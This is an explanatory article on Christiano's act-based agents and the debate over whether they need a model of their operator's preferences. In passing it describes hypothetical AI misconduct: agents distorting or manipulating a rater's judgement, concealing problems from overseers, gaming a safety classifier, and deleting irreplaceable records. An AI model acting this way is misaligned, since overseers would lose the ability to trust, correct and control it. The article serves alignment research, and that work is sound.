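# Act-based agents and whether they need a model of their operator's preferences

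## What act-based agents are and what a model of the operator can mean

An act-based agent is a proposed kind of AI system that chooses each action by predicting what its operator, the person it works for, would do, approve of or prefer in the short term. It has no long-term goal of its own. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), set out the idea in blog posts in 2014 and 2015 as an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which chooses actions for their expected effect on some objective. Most people writing about AI safety at the time assumed machines would be goal-directed and asked how to make their goals agreeable. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano worried that machines as clever as people, with objectives of their own, might shape the future as much as people do. He thought an agent without such objectives would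 be easier to define and would cope better with errors in its design.

Every version of the proposal relies on predictions about a person, so every version would seem to need a model of that person. Researchers have disagreed about this. Some think a rough prediction is enough, some would have the agent ask its operator more and model people less, and others want it to carry an explicit representation of what the operator wants. They disagree partly about how AI systems will behave, and partly because people in the debate use the word "model" for at least four different things.

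### Three decision rules

Christiano put three designs under the act-based heading. In what follows, s stands for the situation and a for an action.

An imitation-based agent has a prediction P(a | s) of how likely the operator is to take each action in the situation, and it draws its own action from that distribution:

a ~ P(a | s)

In *Against mimicry* Christiano describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its operator would do and does that. If the operator would do something in seven cases out of ten, so does the agent. Elsewhere, when he lists the three act-based designs, he defines the imitator differently, as taking the action that the operator would *tell* it to take. An operator would not pick up a red-hot casting with his hands, but he may well tell a robot to. *Against mimicry* narrows this gap by picturing the operator running the machine by remote control, so that his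 outputs have the same format as the agent's. A person steering a steel gripper would pick up the casting. Some of the gap remains, because people routinely order things that they could not do by remote control, and an order such as "stack those blocks" does not specify any of the motor commands. The definitions also call for different training data, a record of behaviour for the first and a record of instructions for the second.

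An approval-directed agent takes the action with the highest expected rating:

choose the a that maximises E[R(s, a)]

R(s, a) is the rating, say between 0 and 1, that the operator would give the action if he considered it at length. In *Approval directed agents* the operator is Hugh and the agent is Arthur. Hugh normally doesn't rate actions himself. Arthur estimates the ratings Hugh would give, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. Arthur can also estimate how Hugh would rate an action if he had more time, assistants, powerful computers and hindsight. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the quality of his decisions is limited by the less capable of the two.

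The rule depends on what the operator's ratings mean as well as on how well the agent predicts them. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive over a bridge. Arthur thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. One of Christiano's remedies is for Hugh to rate by the stakes, with a very low score for a collapse and a small deduction for needless caution. If, for illustration, a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse 0 and staying put 0.995, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur stays put.

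A narrow value learner first infers what the operator is trying to do and then acts on it:

infer preferences u from the evidence D, then choose the a that maximises E[u(s, a) | D]

Here u covers the operator's subgoals and instrumental values, the things he wants as steps towards something else. In Christiano's examples from *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the agent learns that he wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or that he wants to fix a particular bug without introducing new ones. It may correct mistakes that he would recognise as mistakes, but it does not pursue wildly different short-term goals on the theory that they serve his deeper values better. An ambitious value learner, at the other end of the spectrum, learns preferences over very long-term outcomes and could keep pursuing its operator's goals after he died.

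The rules can lead to different actions, as in this hypothetical case. An assistant has to free space on a full server, and its operator would behave and judge as follows.

| Option | How often he would do it | Rating he would give it on consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the old logs | 70% | 0.6 |
| Compress the archive | 10% | 0.9 |
| Ask colleagues what can go | 20% | 0.7 |

The imitation-based agent deletes the logs seven times in ten. Its average rating is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.65. The approval-directed agent compresses the archive every time and gets 0.9. There is nothing strange about an operator who thinks best of the thing he seldom does; perhaps compressing costs him an hour and deleting costs him a minute. (An imitator that always took the likeliest action, instead of sampling, would always delete, for a rating of 0.6.)

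The table does not determine what the narrow value learner does. If it infers that the operator would like to keep the logs but doesn't want to spend the hour compressing them, it compresses them, since that now takes the machine's time instead of his. If it infers that he regards old logs as clutter, it deletes them. His habits are consistent with both inferences, which is the standard difficulty with inferring preferences from behaviour.

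### How short is "short-term"?

All three designs aim at what the operator would do or want now rather than how he would like the world to turn out, but the line between the two is blurry. Christiano illustrated this with a machine choosing a chess move for someone. That person has preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), what it leads to (he does not want to lose the bishop) and the result of the game. More broadly, he wants people to respect his research team, which a win would help with, and he wants a fulfilling life. More narrowly, he may have preferences about the individual steps of thought that produce the move. Each of these preferences is a little broader or narrower than the next, and Christiano admitted that he did not know which of the differences mattered, or at what scale mistakes stop being harmless.

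The meaning of "act-based" has also changed. According to the *List of resolved confusions about IDA* by Wei Dai, who spent years questioning Christiano about his proposals, the term used to mean a simple kind of AI that tries to do the same kind of thing a human would do. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's later scheme for training stronger agents from people who work with weaker ones.) Dai says most people now use it for an AI that satisfies someone's short-term preferences on reflection, meaning what that person would want to happen next if they had a long time to think about it, perhaps with help from AI assistants. He remarks that this no longer seems particularly "act-based".

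Discussion of Dai's gloss used the game-playing program AlphaZero as an illustration. Its long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network picks before any search, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it picks after a great deal of search. Christiano added that, for a reasonable player, the preference at the limit of reflection is the true probability of winning given each move. A short-term preference in this sense therefore need not be short-sighted. For example, a person who on reflection would turn down a bag of sweets because of its effect on his health has a short-term preference against the sweets.

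This difference affects how much the agent has to know. Under the older meaning, it predicts acts, which anyone can check by watching, while under the newer one it predicts the conclusion of reflection that will usually never take place. Dai points out that an agent may correctly learn that its operator currently wants to be able to correct it, but incorrectly infer that he would think otherwise after reflection. Approval-direction involved reflection from the start, since Hugh's rating is the one he would give after considering the action at length, but Christiano preferred a modest amount of reflection there. The result of a few hours' thought at a desk under normal conditions is easier to predict than the result of a very long deliberation, which might change the operator's priorities or persuade him that he is living in a simulation.

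### Is approval-direction a kind of imitation?

Whether approval-direction counts as imitation depends on how broadly one defines imitation. Machine-learning researchers often use "imitation learning" to include methods that infer a person's goals and then pursue them, and approval-direction probably fits that usage. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has suggested thinking of it as imitating a peculiar human who deliberates for a while before every action. Christiano notes that if the agent, Arthur, can predict exactly how its overseer, Hugh, will rate each action, and Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, then Arthur does exactly what Hugh would tell it to do, which is one form of imitation.

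Christiano presents one of his programming examples as approval-direction, but it could also reasonably be called imitation. He had written a function that used a crude heuristic to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B", trained a model to predict his label, and used it to decide when to apply A, when to apply B and when to ask him for more labels.

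An imitator can also turn into an approval-directed agent. *Against mimicry* describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. He succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail just as he does. By many natural measures of similarity, its best imitation is to fail every time, because the human never takes ten seconds to succeed. But anyone using the robot would want the slow success. Christiano's fallback is to let the robot maximise an objective, for instance a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. That makes the imitator an approval-directed agent whose rater answers a slightly unusual question.

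Even so, it seems better to distinguish the categories by decision rule. An imitator samples from a distribution, while an approval-directed agent searches for the action with the highest estimated approval, whether or not that estimate is correct.

### Four things people call a model

The least demanding kind of operator model is an act predictor, a function from situations to the operator's likely actions. The middle column of the server table is an act predictor for a single situation, and a neural network fitted to records of the operator's actions is another example. An act predictor need not include his reasons for acting.

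An approval predictor takes a situation and an action and returns the operator's likely rating. In machine learning this is called a reward model. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose learning a reward function from interaction with the user, then using reinforcement learning to train an agent to score well on it. In the easy case that Christiano considers, the designer already has a system that knows a lot about people and can answer questions in plain language. The designer asks it how the operator, Hugh, would rate the action on a scale from 0 to 1 if he had a few hours to decide. In a harder case, the designer has only a learner that fits labelled examples, so it has to learn to predict approval from the ratings alone.

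An explicit preference model is a separate part of the system that represents what the operator wants in a form somebody could inspect. His acts and ratings follow from the preferences it represents. For the server, it might record that he wants 200 gigabytes free, wants to keep anything an auditor could ask for, and dislikes bothering colleagues, with a weight on each.

A mind model also represents how he thinks, including his beliefs, plans and errors. It could record that he has forgotten the compression tool exists, or that he wrongly believes the logs are backed up. A preference model without this information could correctly represent what would suit him and still predict his actions poorly.

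Any of this information can also be implicit, which means that the agent's policy (its mapping from situations to actions) encodes it without a separate component. Shah writes in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) that imitation learning can produce the behaviour people want without explicitly representing preferences, but that any method that scales to human intelligence will have to infer preferences, "though perhaps implicitly". *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* similarly argues that a flexible system that learns to imitate human decisions should end up with a good approximation of the mental process behind them, which involves planning. If this is right, a plain act predictor could contain a mind model without anyone having designed it in.

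In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano calls two decision procedures "model-free". In reinforcement learning, a method is model-free if it doesn't use a model of how the environment responds to actions, so a model-free agent may still contain a very detailed predictor of its operator.

### What each design needs by definition

The imitation-based agent needs an act predictor because it acts by sampling from one. If an act predictor counts as a model of the operator, the agent has such a model and the question is settled. But the agent's definition does not mention preferences or minds.

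The approval-directed agent, as Christiano first described it, needs an approval predictor because it estimates a rating for each action and compares the ratings. His later proposal, in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, relaxes this requirement. A learner proposes an action, and about 99 times in 100 the system carries it out. In the remaining cases, a second learner may challenge the proposal. If it does, the operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from other approval-directed agents. The first learner learns to propose actions that would score well if the operator reviewed them, without having to rate every option. For example, it could be a network that takes the state of a full server as input and outputs "compress the archive". Any information the network has about what the operator would approve of is then implicit in its policy.

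Of the three, only the narrow value learner needs preferences by definition, at least as Christiano defines it, because it learns the operator's subgoals and acts on them. The natural way to build one is with an explicit preference model. Shah uses the term more broadly, for anything that produces the wanted behaviour in some limited domain, and so counts imitation as its simplest form. A commenter pointed out that approval-directed agents fit Shah's definition but not Christiano's. Shah agreed that the definitions differ but thought they referred to the same thing, since a good enough imitator or approval-directed agent would have to learn instrumental goals and values to work.

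None of the three definitions requires a mind model. In practice, though, an act predictor or an approval predictor may need to contain a preference model or a mind model to be good enough for the job. Whether it does is an open question, as are how accurate that model would have to be and whether an agent does better when the knowledge in it is explicit.

In the server example, the difficulty begins if we add a fourth option, which is to upload the old logs to an outside storage company and delete the local copies. The operator has never done or rated this.

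An imitator that works from the table needs no understanding of the operator, but it gives the upload a probability of zero and so never tries a useful new option. An imitator that generalises has to estimate how likely the operator would be to upload the logs, and that depends partly on whether he has heard of the service, which is a fact about his beliefs.

If the upload is among the actions to compare, the approval-directed agent has to estimate its rating, and in particular whether that rating is above 0.9. Past ratings leave this unclear. Uploading keeps the data, as does compressing the archive, which he rates highly, but it also gives the firm's logs to strangers, which none of the three rated options does. The narrow value learner needs to know how much he cares about confidentiality and some facts about the storage company.

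Not all three necessarily need his attitude to confidentiality. A predictor fitted to the ratings of thousands of other system administrators might give the upload 0.2 without representing anything about this man. An agent might also treat the lack of any precedent as a reason to ask, an action he rates at 0.7.

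## The view that a rough prediction of the operator is enough

Christiano accepts that an act-based agent has to predict its operator, but he thinks it needs only rough predictions, and very little knowledge of people, to avoid doing anything disastrous. He also thinks nobody has to write down a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes by how good they are) for it to pursue. An agent deciding whether to upload server logs may well misjudge how much its operator cares about confidentiality. Christiano would treat this as an ordinary mistake, like misjudging how much space the logs will take up, and not as the kind of disaster he worries about.

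### The crater argument

In his post about act-based agents on Arbital, a website that hosted articles and debates about AI safety, Christiano argues that an agent needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its operator does not want to be killed. This guess is enough to keep the agent from killing him under all three decision rules. An imitation-based agent won't predict that he would order his own death, an approval-directed agent will predict a terrible rating, and a narrow value learner will infer that killing him would not serve his short-term goals, such as fixing a bug or keeping an appointment.

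Christiano then describes a landscape of possible interpretations of what people want. One is right, and many near it are wrong in some respect. He thinks an agent that held almost any of these nearby interpretations would still ask the operator what to do and would not manipulate him. The operator's answers would then move the agent towards the right interpretation. Christiano calls this region a crater, and the designers only have to build an agent whose initial interpretation falls somewhere inside it.

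He developed the second half of this argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible agent, in his broad sense of the word, helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Such an agent may have a slightly distorted idea of its overseer's preferences when it helps to design its successor. But it knows that the overseer would like the distortion to shrink, so it tries to give the successor the overseer's preferences rather than a copy of its own. A different kind of agent has long-term values close to the operator's and accepts correction only because correction serves those values. Christiano thinks a slight difference in values could turn that agent and its operator into adversaries.

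The argument works only if the important predictions are easy, and Christiano gives some reasons to think they are. An agent does not need an accurate model of a person's preferences to predict that he wants his robot to turn off when he presses the off button, or that he doesn't want it to lie to him. Judging whether a described plan misleads somebody is also easier than inventing a plan that would, so an agent clever enough to deceive its operator should be clever enough to predict his objection. Predictions should improve as agents become more capable, and people will see how good the predictions are long before the agents are dangerous.

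Christiano grants that this mostly applies to situations like those the agent encountered in training. A learned predictor may fail in unfamiliar situations, so he relies on adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a system misbehave and then train the system on those inputs.

Jeremy Gillen thinks most of the danger lies in this exception. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but has to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests on the lake soon expose the leaks, but finding the problems that don't appear there takes a theory of how the ocean differs. Gillen argues that AI developers mostly lack such a theory, and that training a system on examples of its bad behaviour may hide the cause without removing it. An agent that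 wants its developers to correct it doesn't help much, because it too is guessing how it will behave in conditions it has not met.

This seems to weaken the claim that the agent will converge on the right interpretation more than the claim that it can guess its operator wants to stay alive, because operators can correct only the errors that somebody notices. Gillen goes further and calls the iterative path "near guaranteed to fail". He bases this on working through ways an imagined AI design could pass every test and still go wrong later, and he admits that this method can bias the estimate in either direction.

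### Replacing the operator's answers with predictions

Christiano's most careful argument came out of a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. Yudkowsky favoured a task agent, or "genie", which carries out limited instructions and checks with its operator before and during the work. Christiano replied that a task agent gets its objectives by asking a person, while an act-based agent gets them by predicting what the person would say if asked. As far as he could see, the only advantage of asking was that it avoided prediction errors.

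To isolate that advantage, he described how to turn any task agent into the most similar act-based agent:

1. Take a task agent that behaves safely when its operator is involved.
2. Find every point at which it would consult him or give him a chance to intervene.
3. At each of these points, contact him with some small probability.
4. Otherwise, predict his response and carry on exactly as if he had given it.

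Christiano called the result a "pseudo-genie". It differs from the original only in using predicted answers, so he asked what new failures the predictions could introduce.

- **Weak claim:** the pseudo-genie will have no catastrophic failure unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie has a catastrophic failure.
- **Strong claim:** if the operator behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will have no catastrophic failure unless it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, or the real genie has a catastrophic failure.

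Some arithmetic shows why he needed the strong claim. If the agent predicts n answers, and each has a probability ε of being inaccurate, the weak claim gives

P(pseudo-genie catastrophe) ≤ P(genie catastrophe) + nε

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 predicted answers and 1% of them are inaccurate. The bound nε is then 100, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The strong claim replaces ε with δ, the probability that a prediction is obviously and badly wrong. If δ is one in ten million, the predictions add at most 0.001 to the risk. Christiano thought the weak claim was obvious, but he conceded that its relevance was not, since even the best possible predictor sometimes errs.

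Suppose a task agent would ask the server's operator whether to delete all logs more than a year old, and he would answer "yes, but keep March". A pseudo-genie that predicts a plain "yes" makes an error that a new colleague might make, but no colleague would predict "yes, and wipe the backups while you're at it". The strong claim is that only errors of the second kind can lead to a catastrophe that the original agent would have avoided.

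It also matters that the operator behaves sensibly. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano advises an overseer to make the agent consult the overseer in some high-stakes cases even when it correctly knows what the overseer wants, so that it will also do so when it only believes it knows. If an operator follows this policy, the most likely answer at the critical points is "come and ask me", and a pseudo-genie that predicts this will go and ask.

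Christiano explicitly set aside the possibility that the agent believes it is in a simulation and that a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the simulated operator. Given that belief, the agent might reasonably predict that its next instructions will be appalling, and carry them out in the real world. He called the strong claim "far from perfect reassurance" for this reason. He returned to the problem in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, noting that it may be hard to train a system to predict what it will really observe if most copies of it are simulated and will observe something else. Anyone who could run such simulations with few resources would have a motive to influence the predictions of powerful systems this way. *Approval directed agents* describes a more mundane version, in which someone other than the operator enters false ratings. The agent may change its behaviour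 as soon as it expects such ratings, before anyone enters them.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim, but he doubted that the agents people should build would predict well enough at the critical moments. Christiano described the argument as about one step in ten of the act-based approach. If the argument works, anyone who can build a safe agent with a person in the loop has a fairly clear path to building one that rarely needs the person.

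Christiano cared about this because he thought consultation would become impractical. A person who has to make every medium-term and long-term decision is already a bottleneck. To decide well, they may also need advice from other AI systems, which have to consult people too. If each decision required ten others, there would be a thousand decisions three levels down. He argued that the human effort can therefore grow exponentially, rather than by a large fixed factor such as a hundred.

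### Why he expects prediction errors to be harmless

Christiano did not expect algorithms to predict people accurately, but he thought their errors would be tolerable because "the resulting failures don't look malignant". In the debate on Arbital, he said the failures to worry about are those in which a capable system works hard towards goals alien to people. Anyone who thinks mispredicting the operator is catastrophic has to explain how it leads to such a failure. He argued that as long as the designers have correctly built the agent to serve what people want, a mistake about what people want makes it do something slightly wrong for a while, as a mistake about anything else would.

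*Approval directed agents* describes a day when Hugh, the overseer, feels apathetic and rates actions superficially. Arthur, the agent, does half-hearted work rather than pursuing a warped version of Hugh's values, and Hugh soon notices unless he has approved of actions that conceal the problem. An agent with a misspecified goal would have a reason to conceal the problem even without his approval. Christiano also considers simple ignorance fairly benign. Even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him sweets and disapprove of actions that take control away from him. An agent that understood little more than this would probably be inert, and Hugh could deal with deeper misunderstandings by approving when the agent decides to consult him.

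Christiano put the question to Yudkowsky in terms of his own death. He expected that a pseudo-genie, predicting his instructions, would not predict any that foreseeably led to its killing him, except in extraordinary circumstances or where he had agreed to die. This does not require complete knowledge of human values or a subtle definition of dying. He then asked whether losing control of one's machines was really so much subtler than dying that a predictor would get the second right and the first wrong. (He suspected that an agent was more likely to kill its user directly than to create a hostile superintelligence.)

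He also suggested leaving a margin for error by having a classifier flag any instruction with at least a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection from the operator. With a threshold that low, the classifier could be quite inaccurate and still catch most of the instructions the operator would object to. But Christiano expected this to work only for predicted instructions that nobody had optimised to get past the classifier. The researcher Ryan Carey pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that an agent that searches for whatever scores best is a harder case.

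Small errors could still accumulate. Alex Zhu responds to this concern in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), an account of Christiano's views that Christiano endorsed as reasonable. Zhu says that people also make subtle mistakes that add up, and that the aim is an assistant that never tries to cause a catastrophe. He thinks the assistant can get the details of people's values wrong as long as it recognises major catastrophes such as nuclear war, which are fairly obvious.

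This assurance is narrower than "harmless" suggests. An agent might delete the only copy of some records because it wrongly predicted that its operator would approve. It has no alien goal and will not resist when the operator tells it to stop, but the records are lost. Christiano's case is strongest for errors that an operator can notice and reverse. For other errors, he has to rely on the claim that the worst irreversible acts are also the ones an agent can most easily predict people would forbid.

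### Whether following instructions needs less prediction

Christiano doubted that an agent that only follows instructions could manage with a much poorer model of the person who gives them. In another exchange on Arbital, he discussed the instruction "paint all the cars pink". An act-based agent treats this instruction as evidence about which individual steps its operator would approve of. The operator presumably does not want paint on the windscreens or on strangers' cars, although he mentioned neither. A task agent given the same instruction would have to work out the same things.

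General prohibitions have the same problem. Christiano argued that to obey "do no harm", an agent has to predict what its operator would call a harm or which precautions the operator would advise. He saw little hope of a direct definition that avoided this. If he is right, a task agent that consults its operator still needs predictions of similar quality, and it needs a great deal of the operator's time as well. Yudkowsky thought that an agent could learn to avoid unnecessary side effects far more easily than it could learn what people value, but Christiano was sceptical.

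"Similarly good" may be too strong. To ask about the logs, an agent has to predict that its operator will care what happens to them. That is easier than predicting what he will decide, which the agent doesn't have to do. But it is still a prediction about him, and an agent that gets it wrong won't know to ask.

Christiano thought that predicting people as well as people predict each other would be "complete overkill" for his argument. He therefore concluded that if an AI surpassed humans at everything, including reasoning about humans, there would be no reason to keep a person involved in its decisions. On this view, the operator of an early task agent supplies an ability that the machine lacks, whereas people who work on controlling AI usually think of the human as supplying the goals.

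### Turning the remaining problems into learning problems

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to work out in advance how to solve problems such as limiting an agent's side effects and keeping it from trying too hard at a task. Christiano preferred to leave as much of this as possible to learning. For example, the operator would reject plans with huge side effects, and the agent would learn from the rejections to avoid such plans, without anyone having to define "side effect".

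Christiano gave Yudkowsky several reasons for making a difficulty part of a learning problem. How hard it is then becomes an empirical question, so the two of them could disagree and eventually find out who was right. A vague philosophical issue also becomes a precise technical one, such as how to get a higher reward in some reinforcement-learning environment. Future researchers will have better learning algorithms, so present ones should look for whatever learning cannot handle and postpone the rest. Lastly, hand-coding has a poor record compared with learning. By that time, even probabilistic reasoning seemed to Christiano like something agents should learn for themselves.

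He did not rule out working on some problems by hand, but he wanted to set everything up as a learning problem first, see which parts looked both hard and important, and then concentrate on those. Yudkowsky did not object to trying both approaches in parallel, but he worried that no test would settle the disagreement before the point where a mistake would be fatal.

### Approval in place of a utility function

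*Abstract approval-direction* sets out most fully why Christiano thinks that designers can do without a utility function. In it he compares two agents:

approval-directed: choose the a that maximises V(a)

goal-directed: choose the a that maximises E[U | a]

An act-based agent maximises V(a), the extent to which the operator would consider a a good action upon reflection. A goal-directed agent maximises U, which scores how the world turns out. One could call V a utility function of a sort, but it only has to rank the agent's possible next actions, rather than entire futures as U does.

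The designers of the approval-directed agent can therefore leave more questions open. Designers of a reliable maximiser of U may have to settle on a decision theory (a rule for choosing under uncertainty, including when others can predict the choice), a way to handle infinite values and tiny probabilities, and a prior (the probabilities the agent assigns before it sees any evidence). An agent with a mistaken U or prior may have no reason to correct it. The approval-directed agent also needs provisional answers to such questions, but if its decision theory recommends something repugnant, the operator would disapprove of the act, so it would score low on V. This agent also won't try to ensure that later systems share its prior unless the operator would approve of that.

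Christiano thinks the same mechanism makes the agent accept correction. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, in which an agent considers taking its operator's brain apart to learn everything it contains about his preferences. An agent that wants to know U precisely could find this worthwhile, but an approval-directed agent only has to predict that the operator would object. If the operator strongly instructs it to turn off, it does so even if it believes it could serve him better by staying on, because turning off is what he approves of. He might make an exception for an emergency, but he would base it on what the agent actually knew. Christiano concedes that a reasoner ought to be able to recognise that its own reasoning may be flawed, and that approval-direction, which leaves that judgement to the operator, does not explain how.

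V also requires much less reflection. To judge how good an entire future is, a person might have to think about billions of years of history in worlds as strange to him as the present would be to the first farmers. Christiano argues that to judge an action well enough to guide an AI system, a person needs to know everything the system knows "and nothing more".

He illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the AI's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A. An operator who has the same evidence and thinks about it for at least as long will also prefer A. The AI can then choose equally well by predicting the operator's verdict instead of the diamond's location, and nobody has to open a box first. But if the AI has an X-ray of the boxes that the operator has not seen and wouldn't understand, predicting the operator's verdict is no longer a good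 way to choose.

Christiano admits that somebody still has to define "the operator" and "upon reflection", and that building a system that reliably maximises V may be nearly as hard as the whole problem of controlling AI. He argues that U raises equally serious difficulties of both kinds, so they are no reason to prefer U. He preferred to train the agent on ratings people had actually given. This makes V concrete, but it limits reflection to perhaps a week of work with existing AI systems and gives the agent an incentive to find actions that distort the rater's judgement.

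### The limit set by the operator's ability

The X-ray case illustrates the main drawback that Christiano accepts, which is that the less able of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, Arthur should play the best moves, but he plays the ones Hugh would judge best. Christiano says that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, and that this is in a sense why they are robust. For an agent to act wisely, its user has to be roughly its intellectual peer.

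Christiano thinks this is less demanding than it sounds, partly because the deliberation is hypothetical. Hugh would have to be close to Arthur in ability, but he could take days to evaluate a decision that Arthur makes in seconds. Zhu's FAQ estimates how much extra time might compensate for lower ability. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 points multiplies the time by 100. Then someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. If one accepts the assumptions, enough time can make up for lower ability. But nobody can collect a rating that takes two billion years, and Christiano preferred a few hours of reflection.

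Hugh can also rate smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than its final move. A program may make billions of these choices a second. If Arthur can predict what Hugh would think of each one after careful consideration, the system could be much cleverer than Hugh. Hugh's assistants can include other act-based agents.

Agents can help more with oversight as they become more capable. Arthur might begin by advising Hugh on how to be a better overseer and later oversee a more powerful successor himself. In Christiano's later version of this idea, as Zhu describes it, many copies of the current agent form a team that is far more capable than one copy. The team trains a new agent that is stronger than a single copy but much weaker than the team. The team audits the new agent's reasoning at random and penalises it heavily for anything subversive.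 The process then repeats with copies of the new agent. Zhu lists four major open problems: guaranteeing how the agents behave in the worst case, extracting useful information from their reasoning, defining corrigibility formally, and combining well-behaved agents into a team without making the team misbehave.

Christiano wanted the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable. By then, he expected all current thinking about AI to be obsolete.

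Steven Byrnes rejects this training scheme but wants to save the idea of approval-direction. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he still regarded the ability limit as unsolved. He imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The supervisor cannot rate the plan because he has no idea what the phrase means, and a learned imitation of him inside the AI cannot rate it either. Byrnes sees a second problem when the imitation diverges from the real supervisor.

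He finds a partial parallel in human pride. Someone who admires an honest mentor may refuse to trick the mentor, even if the trick would work, because they imagine what the mentor would think of the plan. Byrnes adds in the comments that the imagined approval of someone who knows no string theory can guide a string theorist in this way. Imagining the mentor's reaction can rule out faking the results, but it can't help the theorist choose which equation to try next.

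## The view that agents should ask the operator and model people less

Yudkowsky thought that Christiano had moved the hard part of the problem without making it easier. If an agent is safe as long as it predicts its operator correctly, whoever builds the predictor must still solve the problems that the rest of the design avoids. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents*, a page of notes on doubts about the idea, quotes an objector who suspected it of "sweeping the same unsolved issues under the rug".

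Yudkowsky preferred a task agent, which has less to predict because it asks its operator and leaves long-term thinking to people. Other researchers have gone further and suggested keeping detailed knowledge of people out of the agent.

### Who does the long-term thinking

A task agent and an act-based agent might both delete old logs because a tidy server will help the firm through an audit next year. In the debate on Arbital, Yudkowsky said the two differ in who connects the logs to the audit. The task agent's operator makes that connection before giving the order, so the agent only has to delete the logs. The act-based agent has to work through its operator's forecast of the audit to predict which step the operator would approve of.

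Yudkowsky was responding to Christiano, who had opened the thread by saying that all act-based agents are task agents if task agents are the ones that rely on people's ability to find short-term strategies with good long-term results. Christiano added that this means the ability of people working together with other such agents. An act-based agent does rely on that ability to set the standard it tries to meet. But when nobody consults the operator, the agent must also do the operator's share of the thinking.

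Yudkowsky gave the example of a cautious task agent ordered to make a burrito. The agent has to know what counts as a burrito, and Arbital suggests drawing a simple boundary around some examples that lets in as little else as possible. The agent does not have to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, or whether making this burrito was truly the right thing to do, and it probably couldn't. Yudkowsky thought that making the burrito safely was not easy, but plausibly much easier than getting "full, correct predictive coverage of humans".

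A predictor that is right 99% of the time may still lack coverage, because it may be wrong in every case of some rare and important kind. Yudkowsky suspected Christiano of treating all predictions about humans as equally difficult because the same learning methods apply to them, though he admitted this was probably a caricature. Christiano called that position obviously crazy, since algorithms can already make some predictions about people and won't be able to make others until people are obsolete. Both thought the difficulty varies, but they disagreed about whether the predictions that prevent a catastrophe are among the easy ones.

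### Mistakes that are reasonable on the data

Christiano made the strong claim that replacing the operator's answers with predictions does not cause a catastrophe unless some prediction is obviously and badly wrong. Yudkowsky (2015) asked who would find the error obvious. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red" again, which the person can see is badly wrong but the AI cannot.

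The AI has reasoned well. One standard estimate of the chance that a run of n identical results will continue is Laplace's rule of succession:

P(red again) = (n + 1) / (n + 2) = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

A cleverer AI with the same evidence would make the same prediction. Yudkowsky concluded that "obviously wrong" in the strong claim has to mean obviously wrong to the human, and that a good prediction has to be accurate, however reasonable it was given the data. He thought a person should stay involved precisely because what the person would object to may differ from what a good modeller would expect.

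On the server, the operator might have approved nine deletions of folders that nobody had opened for a year. A tenth folder has also gone unopened for a year, but it holds the only recordings of a colleague who has died. An agent that records only the age and size of folders will predict a tenth approval. A system that has learnt from a great deal of human writing would probably avoid this mistake, so the example doesn't establish how many such mistakes a well-read predictor would still make. It does show that an error can be obvious to the operator without being a sign of bad prediction.

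Yudkowsky was more worried about small divergences that add up. Suppose a person makes an important remark, such as "has anybody tested the backups?", in about one out of a hundred rounds of instructions. In any single round he probably won't make it, so a predictor that always gives the most likely response will never produce it. Yudkowsky supposed that the remark's absence from all hundred rounds would be catastrophic.

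An agent that samples from the right distribution, as the imitation-based agent does, would do better. If it includes the remark with a probability of 1% in each round, independently, the chance that the remark appears at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

That still leaves a 37% chance of silence. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that someone who had said nothing about backups for 99 rounds would be very likely to mention them in the hundredth, so leaving the remark out then would be a serious error after all. He thought a system with partial coverage might still make that sort of error. There may also be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds.

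Occasional calls to the real operator are of limited help. Yudkowsky accepted the weak claim (that the predictions add no catastrophe unless one of them is inaccurate) only if the operator behaves the same when he has not lived through the last 99 simulated questions. An operator called in round 60 who knows nothing of the first 59 won't know that his question about the backups is overdue. The agent could brief him, but then his answer would depend on what the agent included. Christiano had noted that the operator would have to behave slightly differently with this kind of agent.

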